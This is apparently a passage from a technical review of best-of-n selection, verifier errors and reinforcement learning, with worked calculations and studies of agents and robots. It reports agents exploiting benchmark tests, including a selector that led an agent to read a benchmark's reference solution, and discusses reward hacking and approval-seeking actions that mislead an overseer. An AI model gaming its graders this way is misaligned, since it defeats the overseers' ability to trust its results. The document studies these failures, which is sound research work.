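A verifier that is nearly right at every step can still distort the search's output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows this with a policy that writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, choosing each with equal probability. A string is correct if it contains no *c*. The ideal search would return all correct strings equally often, so about half of the letters would be *a*.

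Now suppose the verifier overrates a partial string by 10% whenever its latest letter is a. A search that samples each letter in proportion to its estimated value then chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters this is hardly noticeable, because the expected number of a's rises by 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, the expected number rises by 238 and the standard deviation is only about 50, so the distribution of outputs barely overlaps the intended one. In general, the distortion grows with the error times the square root of the length, until it is nearly complete.

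Every string in this example is still correct, so only variety is lost. In real text, the overrated feature might be confident wording or superficial progress, and a slight preference for it at each step could fill a long solution with it.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, called VGB, allows the search to undo steps. At each point it weighs every possible next step by the policy's probability for that step times the estimated value after it. It weighs going back one step by the estimated value of the current partial solution, then chooses at random in proportion to the weights. (Half of the time it stays where it is, which the proof requires.)

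Suppose the verifier gives the current partial solution a value of 0.2. If the possible next steps also average 0.2, the search is equally likely to go forward or back. If they average only 0.05, the value of 0.2 was probably too high, and the search has an 80% chance of going back. Going back also helps when the verifier detects a mistake one step late.

In the long run, VGB crosses each link in the tree equally often in both directions. A finished solution has only one link, to the step before it, so how often VGB visits it depends only on the policy's probability for that solution and its final score. If the final score is exact, errors in the intermediate scores slow the search but don't bias the finished solutions. If the final grader accepts wrong solutions, VGB returns them as often as correct ones with the same probability and score. When the final score is itself an estimate, Rohatgi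 and colleagues prove the weaker result that VGB gives most good solutions a reasonable chance of appearing.

The guarantee requires many moves. Under the basic analysis, the number needed to get a finished solution grows with the cube of the solution's length, or with the square in an improved version. The experiments were small, using artificial strings, nested brackets and short Python test cases. The researchers also stopped each search at its first finished solution, which the theory doesn't cover. VGB still matched the intended distribution of strings better than sampling without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length.

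### Selecting an agent's actions before they run

Backtracking is often impractical for agents because it requires restoring the files and programs that an action has changed. *Turn-level best-of-n* avoids this by choosing between actions before running them. At each turn, one model proposes n actions, a second model picks one, and only that action runs. The agent sees the result before the next round of proposals. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of proposals from one to nine raised the success rate from 49.8% to 54.3% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which tests customer-service agents.

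*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether gains like these come from exploits. Two open models proposed the actions, and either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selected among them. Each configuration attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times. A language model then checked all 2,300 passing attempts for exploits, with access to the full record, the tests and the reference solution. The table combines the results for the two selectors.

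| Proposing model | Proposals per turn | Pass rate | Exploits among passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 2 of 261 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 4 of 555 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 3 of 546 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 2 of 169 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 5 of 376 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 1 of 393 |

Bhandari and colleagues summarise the gains in pass rate as 5–10%. Calculated from the counts for individual pairs of models, the gains are about 3 to 5 percentage points for K2-Horizon and 5 to 11 for Qwen. K2-Horizon gained mainly because it ran out of context or hit errors less often, while Qwen submitted fewer wrong solutions. Agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, but the extra proposals and the selector raised total token use to between 3.6 and 8.7 times the baseline.

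The judge found 17 exploits, which made up 0.9% of passing attempts at baseline and 0.7% under selection. With eight proposals and about 34 to 37 turns per attempt, the KL bound is between 41 and 44 nats, so selection could have favoured exploits heavily, but it didn't visibly favour them.

The comparison is imprecise because there were so few cases. Even if all attempts were independent, the data would be consistent with selection either cutting the exploit rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, and may miss the same exploits. It did not examine failed attempts, so the study did not measure exploits that the agents tried without success.

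The choice of selector probably helped. Both selectors were separate models that solve over 80% of these tasks on their own, far more than either model that proposed actions. Their instructions were to pick the action most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to penalise premature submission. They judged actions by the task description and the record so far, without seeing the benchmark's tests. An exploit therefore had to pass the tests and also be picked by a selector that made partly different errors. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a weaker selector or one trained to predict the test result, and either could behave quite differently.

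In one case, the selector itself chose the shortcut on an ambiguous task. It picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository, reasoning that the task's source code probably defined the expected answer. It kept choosing actions that continued this approach until the agent had read the reference solution. Each action could look like progress, so an instruction to favour progress did little to prevent the shortcut once the selector had misjudged what was legitimate.

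Bhandari and colleagues also prove that turn-level selection can't reduce expected success if the chosen actions are, on average, at least as good as the proposing model's usual ones. That average has to cover the situations the agent reaches under selection. In this case, one bad choice led to a situation where the selector kept choosing badly.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) found cases in robot control where choosing among more actions made results worse. The study used a policy that turns camera images and instructions into short sequences of arm movements. At each decision, the policy proposed n candidates, and a simulator predicted what each would do over the next five control steps. The system executed the candidate with the best combined score for safety and task progress.

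The researchers then deliberately added three errors to the simulator. One misplaced objects at random, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. The others made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. The robot also ran in simulation, but without these errors.

In a group of tasks near simulated people, with the arm responding too strongly, the robot finished safely in 82% of episodes with n = 30 and 70% with n = 75. Safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The drop in safe completion is only six episodes out of 50, which could be chance, but safe completion still fell from 77% to 64% when each task was repeated 18 times instead of ten.

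Khattar and colleagues say that they selected the groups with the largest effects after seeing the results. Across all 60 task settings and all three errors, increasing n from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced violations slightly, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The planted errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations, but selection still improved both measures on average. In the group near people, the predicted score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so the decline there doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls.

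Individual decisions give better evidence of exploitation. Khattar and colleagues counted the selected movements that broke a safety rule even though the faulty simulator had predicted they were safe. As n rose from 5 to 75, the count increased from 16 to 42 with the overly strong arm and from 17 to 50 with the overly weak one. With misplaced objects, it rose from 95 to 161, even when the system considered only movements predicted to be safe. The misplaced-object counts aren't fully comparable, because they leave out decisions where no movement was predicted to be safe (268 at n = 5 and none at n = 75). Still, all three errors show the winner's curse, and a filter based on the same simulator can't catch a danger that the simulator fails to predict.

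The remedies helped only in some conditions. At the best settings tried, soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring movement, raised safe completion at n = 75 from 47.8% to 52.2% with the overly strong arm and from 48.7% to 53.0% with the overly weak one. It helped much less with misplaced objects. Reweighting safety and progress improved results in the group near people but made them worse overall with the weak arm.

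Both soft best-of-n results are also higher than the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n achieved with the accurate simulator. That simulator correctly predicts the next five control steps, but a movement that scores well over those steps may not be the best one for finishing the task. Always picking the top-scoring movement can therefore be a mistake even when there is no prediction error.

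## How training pressure and selection pressure combine

Selecting outputs by the same score used in training acts like further training on that score. In an idealised case, a short calculation gives the exact amount of further training to which the selection is equivalent.

### The exponents add

Let π0 be the policy before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average score minus a charge for KL divergence from π0, the objective given earlier, with the price of a nat now written as β. For a single prompt, the best possible policy is

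π1(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the score of answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is called an exponential tilt of π0. With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in score makes an answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as before relative to its rival.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that π1 is the only maximiser of the objective. For any policy μ, the objective equals β ln Z − β·KL(μ‖π1). The first term doesn't depend on μ, and the divergence is zero if μ is π1 and positive otherwise.

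Soft best-of-n, with its weights exp(λr), then selects among n answers drawn from π1. If n is large, the draws contain each answer roughly in proportion to π1, so the result approaches π1 · exp(λr), rescaled. Substituting for π1 gives

π2 ∝ π0 · exp((1/β + λ) · r)

The exponents from training and selection add, so training alone would have produced the same policy with a KL penalty of β/(1 + λβ) per nat. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, selection has the same effect as reducing the penalty from 1/2 to 1/3.

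The number of samples this requires depends on λ. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the divergence between the ideal and actual distributions by sinh²(λ/2)/n. At λ = 1, 100 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.003 nats. At λ = 10, the same guarantee requires about two million. Khalaf and colleagues bring ordinary best-of-n close to an exact tilt by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adding one. For evenly spread scores, this method needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the ideal tilt to reach the same average score.

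Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested a related prediction. They combined the token predictions of a trained model with those of its starting model, extrapolating past the trained model to imitate training with a weaker KL penalty (the penalty for moving away from the starting model). On summaries of Reddit posts, a judging model rated these imitations about the same as models retrained with the weaker penalty, even when the penalty coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.01. The method adjusts token predictions and doesn't select among finished answers, so the result supports the idea that pressure at test time can replace training, but doesn't test the sampling step.

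Liu, Guo and colleagues applied the same extrapolation to a model trained to turn lists of arguments into prose without inventing content. Moderate settings reduced the invented content, but stronger settings made the model copy the arguments word for word and write less coherently.

### The total shift exceeds the sum of its parts

For any answer, ln(π2/π0) is the sum of ln(π2/π1) and ln(π1/π0). Averaged over the answers that π2 produces, the left side is the total divergence and the first term on the right is the divergence due to selection. The remaining term is r/β − ln Z, which averages E2[r]/β − ln Z, where E2 is the average under π2. The divergence due to training is the same expression averaged under π1, or E1[r]/β − ln Z. Therefore

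KL(π2‖π0) = KL(π2‖π1) + KL(π1‖π0) + (E2[r] − E1[r])/β

The last term is positive whenever selection raises the average training score, so the total is then larger than the two parts together.

Suppose scores under π0 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tilt with exponent t moves the mean up by t, leaves the spread unchanged and produces a KL divergence of t²/2 nats from the distribution before the tilt. Training with 1/β = 2 moves the mean from 0 to 2, a divergence of 2 nats. Selection with λ = 1 then moves it from 2 to 3, a divergence of 0.5 nats from the trained model. The total divergence from π0 is 3²/2, or 4.5 nats. The two steps account for 2.5 of these, and the last term in the formula accounts for the other 2.

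In this example the square roots of the divergences add exactly. Gao and colleagues assume the same rule for successive rounds of reinforcement learning, because divergence in their experiments grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps.

With ordinary best-of-n, the excess is smaller. Suppose training has taught the policy to produce in one attempt what used to be the best of m answers from π0. Taking the best of n answers from the trained policy is then equivalent to taking the best of m × n answers from π0. The total KL divergence from π0 exceeds the sum of the divergences added by each stage alone by (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n), which is always less than one nat. For m = n = 16, each stage alone adds 1.84 nats, and the total is 4.55.

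### A hard problem and an easy one

With a pass/fail grader, the ideal tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), and soft selection multiplies them again by exp(λ). Exploits that pass get the same score as correct answers, so neither step changes the ratio between them. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference policy restricted to answers that pass.

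Real training can change the ratio because it reinforces an exploit on every problem where the exploit works. The following illustrative example assumes that this has happened.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy has a 0.1% chance of solving a hard problem and a 1% chance of exploiting the grader. Afterwards the chances are 0.2% and 5%. The system draws 100 answers and returns one that passes.

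| Policy | Exploit, one sample | Exploit, 100 samples | Correct, 100 samples | No answer, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1% | 60.8% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| After RL | 5% | 95.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

Training doubled the chance that a single answer is correct, but the full system returns correct answers less often than before because it returns exploits instead. If training had also exactly doubled the chance of an exploit, the system would have returned a correct answer in 8.1% of runs.

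The same training can help on an easy problem. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 90% and the chance of an exploit stays at 1%, exploits fall from 2.0% to 1.1% of passing answers. The average share of exploits on a mostly easy benchmark could therefore fall even if the share on hard problems rose sharply.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the tilt as a Bayesian update. The starting policy is a prior belief about which answer to give, the score is evidence about each answer, and the trained policy is the updated belief. On this reading, selecting answers with the training grader counts the same evidence twice, while a grader with independent errors adds new evidence.

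Suppose that, after reinforcement learning, answers to the hard problem must also pass a second checker that accepts every correct answer but only a tenth of the exploits. With 100 samples, the system now returns an exploit in 36.0% of runs, a correct answer in 14.4%, and no answer in the rest. It returns correct answers almost four times as often as it did without the second checker, although the policy generates them no more often.

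If the second checker is similar to the first and accepts 90% of the exploits, the system returns exploits in 95.0% of runs and correct answers in 4.2%. The second checker's value depends on how it judges the wrong answers that the first one accepts. This checker might match the better one's accuracy on ordinary wrong answers, but the first checker already rejects those. If the second checker accepts a fraction a of the correct answers and a fraction b of the exploits, it multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct answers by b/a. In this example, b would have to fall to 4% before correct answers became as common as exploits.

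Independence also helps with graded scores. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and independent error, as in the winner's curse example. Training with 1/β = 2 raises the average of each by 2. Selection with λ = 1 and the same grader then raises both averages to 3. Selection with a second grader whose errors are independent also raises average quality to 3, but it leaves the first grader's average error at 2 and raises the second grader's to 1, so the total shift is 7 nats instead of 9. The policy also moves less towards the first grader's largest errors, where exploits are likely.

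The formula for total shift also covers this case, because it depends only on how training produced π1. If selection with a new grader lowers the average training score, for example by rejecting answers that the first grader overrated, the last term is negative. Selection has then reversed some of what training did, and the total shift is smaller than the sum of the separate shifts from training and selection.

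Different graders don't necessarily make different mistakes. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) warns that a panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation against the panel can expose these shared weaknesses. In one production system Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised one of a judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Another language model with similar preferences could easily have approved the new wording, whereas checking the defects themselves exposed the problem.

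Wahi recommends testing whether exploits that fool one grader also fool the others, since agreement within a panel is weak evidence of accuracy. New test problems can reveal that a system has memorised particular cases, but they don't replace a new grader, because a grader with a general bias will apply it to the new problems too. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, which is what we would expect if the models shared some of their errors.

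Retraining the grader also provides new evidence. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers spread a fixed amount of reinforcement learning over k rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh human comparisons for each round, the final gold score would rise by an amount proportional to ln k. The calculation assumes that each new model is as robust as the last, and they did not test it. The benefit would also be smaller if the human raters kept making the same mistakes.

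### Training without a penalty

The derivation assumes a KL penalty, but much RLVR training doesn't use one. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, drops the penalty on the grounds that a policy learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *FIPO* (2026) still uses this recipe as its main baseline.

Setting β to zero in the formula would make the training exponent infinite, so selection would add nothing to it. The objective would then not depend on the base model at all, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Actual training, however, stops after a finite number of updates, each starting from the policy the previous one produced. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that if each of K updates is an ideal tilt with coefficient β, the training exponent is K/β. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered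 Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same result for image generators and warns that the accumulated tilt can amplify reward hacking. Selection then raises the exponent to K/β + λ, which has the same effect as λβ further updates.

This is an approximation because real updates are not ideal tilts, but some evidence suggests that leaving out the KL penalty changes less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at a given distance. They cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when many solutions to a new task exist, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours those close to the original policy.

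Omitting the penalty still has drawbacks. In experiments reported in *APO* (2025), a model for images and text trained without it did better on a visual mathematics benchmark at most stages of training, but consistently worse on general benchmarks.

### Less variety to select from

Training can also reduce how much selection improves the score. A small increase in the exponent raises the average score in proportion to the variance of the scores. In the normal example, training doesn't change the variance, so selection raises the average by the same amount after any amount of training. With a pass/fail grader, the variance shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%. Selection with λ = 1 raises a pass rate of 50% to 73%, but a pass rate of 98% only to 99.3%.

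Real training can narrow the policy more than the ideal tilt does. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes *entropy collapse*, in which the policy rapidly becomes confident about each next token and explores less. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that every model it tested eventually collapsed under standard GRPO. Entropy declined gradually, at a speed that depended on the model and the training problems.

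The ideal tilt preserves the relative frequency of answers with equal scores. *Beyond the Last Loop* notes that without a penalty, any policy that produces only accepted answers gets the maximum reward, even if it always writes the same answer. If that answer is an exploit, selecting with the training grader adds no pressure. A better checker could reject the exploit but would have no correct answer to return.

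The derivation is therefore most informative between these extremes, when training has made exploits more common but the policy still fails often and produces varied answers. Hard problems fit this description better than easy ones.

### When more pressure makes answers worse

A small shift in a policy can do more harm than a large one. Wahi gives an example with three worthless answers, each with a 33% chance, of which the grader wrongly rewards one. Moving the policy 0.28 nats towards one of the other two lowers the chance of the overrated answer to 15%, while moving it only 0.013 nats towards the overrated answer raises that chance from 33% to 40%.

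A small KL divergence does limit the damage. For a pass/fail grader whose only errors are false positives, a general bound in Wahi implies that a shift of d nats can raise the false positive rate by at most √(d/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and no longer constrains the rate.

Whether selection helps or harms also depends on how far training has already gone. Another of Wahi's examples has five possible answers, and the grader overrates two that are rare and poor. The average true reward starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.67 when the exponent is about 6, and falls to 0.40 at 20. Because exponents add, any split between training and selection leads to a point on this curve:

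- Training with an exponent of 2 gives a true reward of 0.51, and selection with λ = 4 raises it to the peak of 0.67.
- Training with an exponent of 6 reaches the peak by itself, and selection with λ = 6 lowers the true reward to 0.57, while the proxy reward rises from 0.79 to 0.87.

The best λ is the best total exponent minus the part that training has already used, so a developer who trains a policy harder on a score should select less strongly on that score. If training has gone past the peak, selecting on the same score can only make the results worse. Liu, Guo and colleagues undid some of the excess by mixing the starting model back in.

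In a second version of the five-answer example, the grader overrates the most common answer instead, and any pressure from training or selection lowers true reward from the start. So a developer can't infer a safe exponent from the size of the shift alone.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* as a way to avoid having to specify a goal for an agent to pursue in the world. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

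Suppose developers train a policy on an overseer's approval, then have it search by scoring many proposed actions for approval before it takes one. If both stages use the same ratings, the agent behaves like one trained harder on approval. Always taking the top-rated action corresponds to an unlimited λ, so the number and variety of proposals determine how much pressure the search applies. Testing the policy without the search could miss most of the agent's errors, as single samples did on the hard problem.

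Combining training with search could be dangerous because the overseer makes mistakes. Training makes overrated actions more common among the proposals, and a wide enough search will find the ones that the overseer overrates most. Some of these may earn a high rating because their description misleads the overseer. The search can't correct such a mistake because it relies on the same judgement. A search over whole plans can also mislead the overseer in more ways than one that rates a single action at a time.

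Christiano's main answer, in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, is that other AI systems can help the overseer. Comparably powerful systems can help the overseer notice misunderstandings, find the strongest objections to an action, or compare rival proposals through a debate. Slightly weaker systems can look beforehand for flaws in the approval process, especially those that would do irreversible damage before anyone could fix them. If this help reveals errors that the training ratings missed, the search brings new evidence, and the sum of the exponents overstates the danger.

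In another essay on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with other systems that serve a user's short-term preferences, and argues that such systems tolerate certain kinds of error. For example, even a vague understanding of people should be enough to rule out killing them. This argument is plausible for obvious harms but less reassuring about actions that look good to the overseer, which a search for approval would favour. AI helpers might also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if developers trained them in the same way.

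The derivation shows that searching for actions the overseer will approve of is about as risky as a certain amount of extra training on that approval, so someone who considers the extra training safe has no special reason to fear the search. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether the overseer's highest-rated actions are the best ones.

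## What sampling still adds after reinforcement learning

In the idealised case, selecting among sampled answers shifts a heavily trained policy as much as an untrained one, provided the policy still produces varied answers. In experiments that use both reinforcement learning and selection, the effect of selection ranges from a gain many times that of reinforcement learning to a loss.

### One reward model used twice

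In an early case that predates reasoning models, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum, citing references. The models first learned to imitate people using the same text browser. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and optimised against it with reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling, and both together.

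For the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-learned model to a single answer from the imitation model 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 offered little benefit over best-of-64 alone, and Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main models. If reinforcement learning had helped as much with best-of-64 as it did with single answers, people would have preferred the combination to best-of-64 alone about 58% of the time.

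They suggest two reasons. Both stages optimised against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, and reinforcement learning had reduced the policy's entropy, so its 64 answers varied less. Overoptimisation would let the reward model's score keep rising while human preference stalled, whereas less variety would limit the score itself.

Best-of-n also had advantages specific to this task. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and then judge what it had found. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n systems, so it may have been less reliable on answers from reinforcement learning. WebGPT is therefore good evidence that using the same reward model for both training and selection can be wasteful, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning and best-of-n are redundant in general.

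### Higher pass@1, lower pass@k

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it measures the loss of variety separately from errors in selecting an answer. For example, suppose a policy solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%. With just four attempts per problem, the policy before training is already slightly ahead.

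Training can lower a model's success rate on a hard problem even if it never rewards a wrong answer there. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but its updates on other problems change the same weights. If those updates favour the model's usual approach, they can make it less likely to try an unusual approach that the hard problem requires.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues found this pattern in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) when they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming-contest problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. On held-out problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7% and pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 26.8% and pass@128 fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. The losses are small (2.5 points is about seven of the 276 held-out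 problems), and the model could write only 256 tokens per answer, far too few for long reasoning.

Yue and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bagirov and colleagues, found that RLVR improved pass@1 on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the base model had higher pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues also observed that RLVR often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

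Pass@k at very large k can overstate the base model's reasoning ability when the grader checks only the final answer. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a policy that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 samples. A higher pass@1024 could therefore reflect more varied guessing as well as more varied reasoning.

### Sharpening compared with learning from rewards

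One explanation for the crossover is that reinforcement learning mostly performs *distribution sharpening*, which makes a model's likely answers even more likely. Sharpening replaces the base policy π with a normalized π^α, where α > 1, and uses no information about correctness. If a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, sharpening with α = 2 raises the wrong answer to 69%. The optimal policy under a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one, and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5 would instead give the right answer 83% of the time.

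Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two by running the same reinforcement learning procedure with different rewards. One was the correctness of the answer to a mathematics problem, and the other was the response's log-probability under the base model.

When rewarded for the probability of its responses, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 58.3% on MATH-500 to 63.5% at its best checkpoint, but ended at 19.6%. The model trained on correctness ended at 66.9%. In a similar run with a larger model, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so the collapse wasn't a failure of optimisation. Every additional token lowers a response's total probability, so the most probable responses tend to be too short. Holding response length constant mostly prevented the collapse.

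On harder contest problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two methods that sharpen at test time did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness improved both pass@1 and pass@k at the values of k tested. This is strong evidence that correctness rewards do more than sharpen, at least for small models on mathematics. The model without this training could still overtake the trained one at larger k.

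### A picker that is not the judge

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with best-of-n often use the same grader to choose the answer and to measure its quality. Bhatnagar (2026) separated these roles in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a study of image generators. A *picker* chose one of the images generated for each prompt, and separate *judges* decided whether that image was correct. The prompts asked for particular objects, counts, colours or positions, so correctness was fairly objective.

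The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of it trained with a form of GRPO, with rewards from an object detector. The picker was a vision-language model not used in this training. An image counted as correct only if a different vision-language model and a different detector both accepted it.

| Model | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 77.8% |

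Selection removed about 30% of failures both before and after reinforcement learning. It added fewer points afterward because there were fewer failures left to fix. So, unlike in WebGPT, training hardly reduced the value of selection. The most likely reasons are that the picker added new information and that the trained model still produced varied images.

The trained model's lead in pass@k shrank from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, but the base model never overtook it. With up to 128 tries on the harder prompts, 20 of the 398 prompts were solved only by the trained model and three only by the base model. Given 1,024 tries, the base model solved ten of those 20. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made rare successes common, but for some prompts the trained model produced images that the base model might never produce.

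Bhatnagar also measured how many images the base model needed to match one image from the trained model. With a perfect picker, it needed about 7.5 on average. With the real picker, it didn't catch up even with 32, because the picker often passed over correct images. The gap between the models depended heavily on the kind of prompt. When a prompt specified no position, a person looking through three base images found a correct one about as often as a single trained image was correct. When a prompt did specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight base images for only 52% of prompts, compared with 92% for one trained image.

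The judges' errors were large enough to change the conclusion. People found the best of 16 images from the base model correct for 70.4% of prompts and a single image from the trained model correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. On the same images, the detector put the gap at 10.8 points, while the vision-language judge put the base model 0.5 points ahead. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong images that the picker had chosen from the base model, but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker had selected images whose faults a vision-language model tends to miss, so a similar model was a poor judge of them. The detector favoured the trained model because it rejected more of the base model's correct images. People didn't check the trained model's best-of-16 images, so the 77.8% in the table is less certain than the results they checked.

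The less often a base model succeeds, the more samples it needs to match a trained model. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs that draw a described picture. The reward was the similarity between the rendered picture and the description, plus similarity to a reference image where one was available. The model's score for combining objects, colours and positions correctly rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. This score measures quality, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of samples. As a hypothetical example, if a base model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts and a trained one 60% of the time, the base model would need about 9,200 attempts to have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

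### Search in programming contests

Programming contests can be used to measure how many points a selector loses when it chooses which programs to submit, because the official tests can score every candidate program while the rules limit how many a contestant may submit. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets six problems worth 600 points in total, divides each into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

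OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further reinforcement learning on code, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and ran them on test inputs it had generated. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, then ranked the groups using a learned score and the programs' test failures. Its 50 submissions per problem earned 213 points, compared with an expected average of 156 for 50 random submissions. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The selection procedure therefore recovered only 28% of the difference between random choice and near-unlimited submission.

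A much simpler filter provided most of the benefit in simulated contests from the website Codeforces. Rejecting programs that failed the public example tests raised the system's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214.

OpenAI's o3 later scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. Through reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. On some problems it wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one, so some of the selection now happened in its chain of thought. OpenAI had also trained o3 much more than o1-ioi, so the result doesn't show how much an elaborate selector would have added to o3.

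*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports the contribution of each stage for two NVIDIA models, Nano (30 billion parameters) and Ultra (550 billion). Both learned from worked solutions by a stronger model, but only Nano then had reinforcement learning on contest problems.

At test time, both used an iterative search called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The prompt for the next round then includes a few of the earlier programs and the official score for each subtask. The table gives scores on the 2025 contest, where a gold medal required 438.3.

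| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | not applied |
| After one round of search | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds of search | 468 | 502 |
| 200 independent programs, all scored | 461 | 505 |

For Nano, reinforcement learning added 11 points and search added 177. But search had a large advantage because it received official scores on the problems it was trying to solve. The chosen checkpoint also came after only 39 reinforcement learning updates.

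Ultra gained 158 points between the first and fifth rounds, compared with 108 for Nano. This comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning reduced Nano's variety, because Ultra is about 18 times as large, had less fine-tuning on contest solutions, and started from a checkpoint that had already gone through RLVR.

The choice of submissions in the first round also explains part of the difference. Scoring 200 independent programs instead of one would have gained Nano 170 points and Ultra 201. The first ten submissions gained Nano 70 of those points but Ultra only 40, which left Ultra more to gain in later rounds. After five rounds, each model had used 50 submissions and scored about as much as it would have with 200 independent programs.

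A version of Ultra adapted for the 2026 contest scored 535.4 under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, compared with 498.27 for the best human. These results show that search can be powerful when the grader is accurate. They can't show whether the search found exploits, because the official tests both guided it and defined success.

### A robot that search made worse

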